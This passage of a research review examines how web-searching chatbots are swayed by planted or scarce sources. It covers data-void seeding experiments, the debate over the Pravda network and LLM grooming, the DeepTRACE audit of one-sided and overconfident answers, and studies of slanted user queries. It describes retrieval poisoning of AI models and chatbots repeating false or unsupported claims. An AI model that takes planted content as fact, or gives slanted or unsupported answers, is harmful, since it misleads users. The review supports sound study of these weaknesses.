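There is more direct evidence that a single page can influence an assistant's answers when little else has been written on the topic. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page on each of 56 thinly covered topics. The page's content or link appeared in 31% of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

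### Deliberate seeding or gaps in coverage?

Researchers disagree about why chatbots cite Kremlin-aligned sites. The dispute centres on the Pravda network, about 150 Moscow-based sites that republish pro-Kremlin material. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time.

In *AI and Data Voids*, NewsGuard editor Sadeghi (2025) argues that the network aims to influence AI models rather than human readers. As evidence, Sadeghi cites its output of tens of thousands of articles a week and a remark by the Kremlin propagandist John Mark Dougan, who told a Moscow audience that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi also describes how several chatbots repeated a Russian state media report that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on Ukraine, although Hansen did not exist.

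Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. On April 22, 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, repeating each prompt four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four of these used the citation to support a false claim.

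The study criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, and for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters. According to the study, NewsGuard also mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Sadeghi's article came out earlier, so it doesn't address these criticisms.

The study argues that gaps in coverage explain the citations of Pravda sites, mainly because only some kinds of prompt led to them. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, five closely matched very specific Pravda stories, and three concerned claims that major outlets had widely debunked. All 34 citations came from the first ten prompts, which were narrow, and they amount to about 11% of the 320 answers to those prompts. The 96 answers about widely debunked claims contained no citations of Pravda sites. If flooding the web had worked in general, these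 sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompt.

This shows where chatbots are vulnerable, but not what the network intends, because a propagandist who deliberately filled gaps in coverage would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but consider it unlikely because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

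Sadeghi agrees that chatbots handle well-covered events reliably and fail where credible reporting is scarce. The two sides disagree about how often chatbots fail and how much deliberate seeding is to blame. Their rates of 33% and 5% come from different chatbots, prompts and scoring rules, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of either seeding or scarce reporting.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a later audit by the research organization Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 18% of the answers, but only two links led to the Pravda network. According to the report, limited access to data makes it impossible to judge whether seeding is happening on a large scale. Citing a Russian state-linked source isn't always a mistake, since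 an answer may quote a Russian ministry to report Russia's position.

The choice of remedy depends partly on what causes the problem. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue recommends blocking or labelling state-linked sources. But The Decoder reports that after Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it cited the network's posts on the Russian platform VK instead. Alyukov and colleagues favour more reliable reporting on neglected subjects, and warnings when a search finds few good sources. Such warnings could help whichever side is right about the network.

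### DeepTRACE: answers to contested questions

An answer can omit one side of a debate without making a false claim. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 168 questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public disputes. The results date from August 27, 2025, and cover ordinary search products and "deep research" modes, in which an agent searches repeatedly and writes a long report.

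GPT-5 split each answer into statements and labelled each one as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral. The rule for one-sidedness was

$$\text{one-sided} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the answer has at least one statement on each side} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A one-sided answer also counted as overconfident if its language got the top score on a five-point confidence scale. The last column of the table is the average number of statements times the average share that were relevant, so it is approximate.

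| Product | One-sided | Overconfident | Relevant statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 124 |
| You.com, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 24 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 7 |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 3 |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5 |
| GPT-5, ordinary web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 14 |

Deep research seems to help somewhat. GPT-5's rate was 15 percentage points lower with deep research than with ordinary search, and Perplexity's fell from over 83% to 63.1%. Perplexity's ordinary search also used very confident language in more than 90% of its answers.

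The rule can both overstate and understate one-sidedness. It counts an answer containing only neutral statements as one-sided, but a report with 100 statements for a ban and one against it as balanced. It is also more likely to count short answers as one-sided. If each relevant statement has a 10% chance of opposing the question's slant, an answer with five relevant statements has a 59% chance of containing no opposing statement, compared with 8% for an answer with 24. The high rates for Copilot and Gemini may therefore partly reflect how little relevant material their answers contained.

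GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to more than half of the questions, and short answers don't explain this, since it had about 124 relevant statements per answer. Its true rate is uncertain because one wrong label in such a long report can make a one-sided answer count as balanced. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared the confidence scores and the checks of sources with human judgments, but reported no such comparison for the labels that determine one-sidedness.

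The wording of the questions probably matters even more. One asks, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer that lists the reasons does what the user asked but fails the test. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also show GPT-5's deep research answers to the questions of why bottled water should be banned and why it shouldn't. Each answer mostly gave reasons for the position in its question. The answer against a ban cited a university where plastic waste rose by 8.5% after a ban because students switched to other bottled drinks.

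That reply also mentioned the environmental reason for a ban before rebutting it. If the judge labelled that sentence as opposing the question's slant, the whole answer would pass. The audit has no neutral versions of its questions, so it can't show how much of the one-sidedness comes from their wording.

A one-sided answer to a slanted question is sometimes appropriate. For example, a student preparing for a debate may want only one side's arguments. But a user who asks why rent control fails may not know that economists and tenants dispute whether it does. An answer would need only one sentence about the dispute to pass the test.

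The audit also doesn't show whether the search returned one-sided pages, because nobody labelled the stance of the sources. A check of the listed pages found that they failed to support 12.5% of the relevant statements from GPT-5's deep research mode and 97.5% of those from Perplexity's. GPT-5's slant could well have come from its sources, but Perplexity's listed pages can't explain most of what it wrote. The 97.5% figure may be too high, since the software couldn't read about 15% of pages and the automated judge agreed only moderately with people.

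Companies have since updated these products, and Lin and Blachez tested ChatGPT-5.5 in 2026. But the 2026 audits of false claims measured accuracy instead of balance, so they don't show whether newer products are less one-sided.

### When users supply the slant

Ordinary users also ask slanted questions. Leung and Urminsky found that the slanted results can change what people do as well as what they believe. They assigned 346 students to google either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then offered them a choice of energy drink to take home. The caffeinated version was chosen by 52% of students who read about benefits and 36% of those who read about risks.

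Asking users to correct for this themselves had limited success. In a small experiment, a second search didn't weaken the link between people's initial and final beliefs. In another, people considered before searching how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs, which cut the gap between the benefits and risks groups from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. The extra question in the jury study also reduced the bias without removing it.

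Leung and Urminsky then built a search engine that broadened the results without telling users. For caffeine, it alternated results for the user's own term with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". People who saw the mixed results rated caffeine's health effects at 4.72 on average, compared with 4.22 for those who saw only results for their own term.

A chatbot version worked similarly. Nearly 800 people asked ChatGPT their own questions about how age affects mental abilities. ChatGPT was instructed to give either the most relevant and accurate answer or a balanced one with several perspectives, both in about 250 words. People who read the balanced answers viewed ageing minds more positively (3.98 compared with 3.40). They found the answers about as useful and relevant as the other group did, which weakens the argument that products must give narrow answers to satisfy users.

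These results measure opinions, so they don't show that the broader answers made anyone more accurate. A more positive view of ageing minds could be more or less accurate. Leung and Urminsky also warn that broader results can show some users more misinformation, as a stance quota can when the question is settled.

Rewriting the query may be a simpler remedy. Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing sometimes did this, changing "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons", but slanted queries about caffeine still shifted users' beliefs. Chat-based search may make the problem worse. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) cites a user study by Sharma and colleagues in which it increased selective exposure compared with conventional search, particularly when the system reinforced users' existing views.

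### How the audits compare with the experiments

One harmful page did far more damage in the health experiments than Kremlin-aligned pages did in the Harvard study. It lowered GPT-5's accuracy on general health questions from 82% to 43%, whereas only 4 of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site in the Harvard study used it to support a false claim. The model in the experiments read only that one page, while a live product usually finds others as well. The experiments may therefore be a better guide to neglected topics than to widely reported ones, which fits the higher failure rates on Taiwanese news.

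*Synthetic Web* found that placing one false article at the top of the search results in an invented web cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65% to 18%, even though true articles were available. But the chatbots in NPR's audit debunked about three-quarters of the false stories. It may help explain the difference that these chatbots were newer and that NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of the stories. NPR also didn't control which pages ranked first, so its audit may have included few cases as difficult as those in the experiment.

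Experiments and audits both show that leading questions affect answers, but the size of the effect varies widely between products. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, a user's wrong guess lowered the accuracy of six models by 15 to 44 points and had no detectable effect on three. In Maristany de las Casas' audit, the share of answers citing Russian state-linked sources rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for prompts that demanded support for a fixed opinion. ChatGPT cited such sources almost three times as often for those demands as for neutral questions, while Grok's citations barely changed. Guerra and colleagues found no evidence of a large effect when they varied only whether the user sounded sceptical, excited or neutral, perhaps because a sceptical tone changes the search less than a false premise does.

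The figures for accurate but slanted material can't be compared directly, because Yang and colleagues reported a stance score (+0.373 after planting supporting documents), while DeepTRACE reported the share of answers that omitted one side. Five answers that argue only for rent control and five that argue only against it would together have a stance score of zero, but all ten would count as one-sided in DeepTRACE. Ten answers that each describe both sides and then conclude in favour of rent control would have a stance score of +1, though none would count as one-sided.
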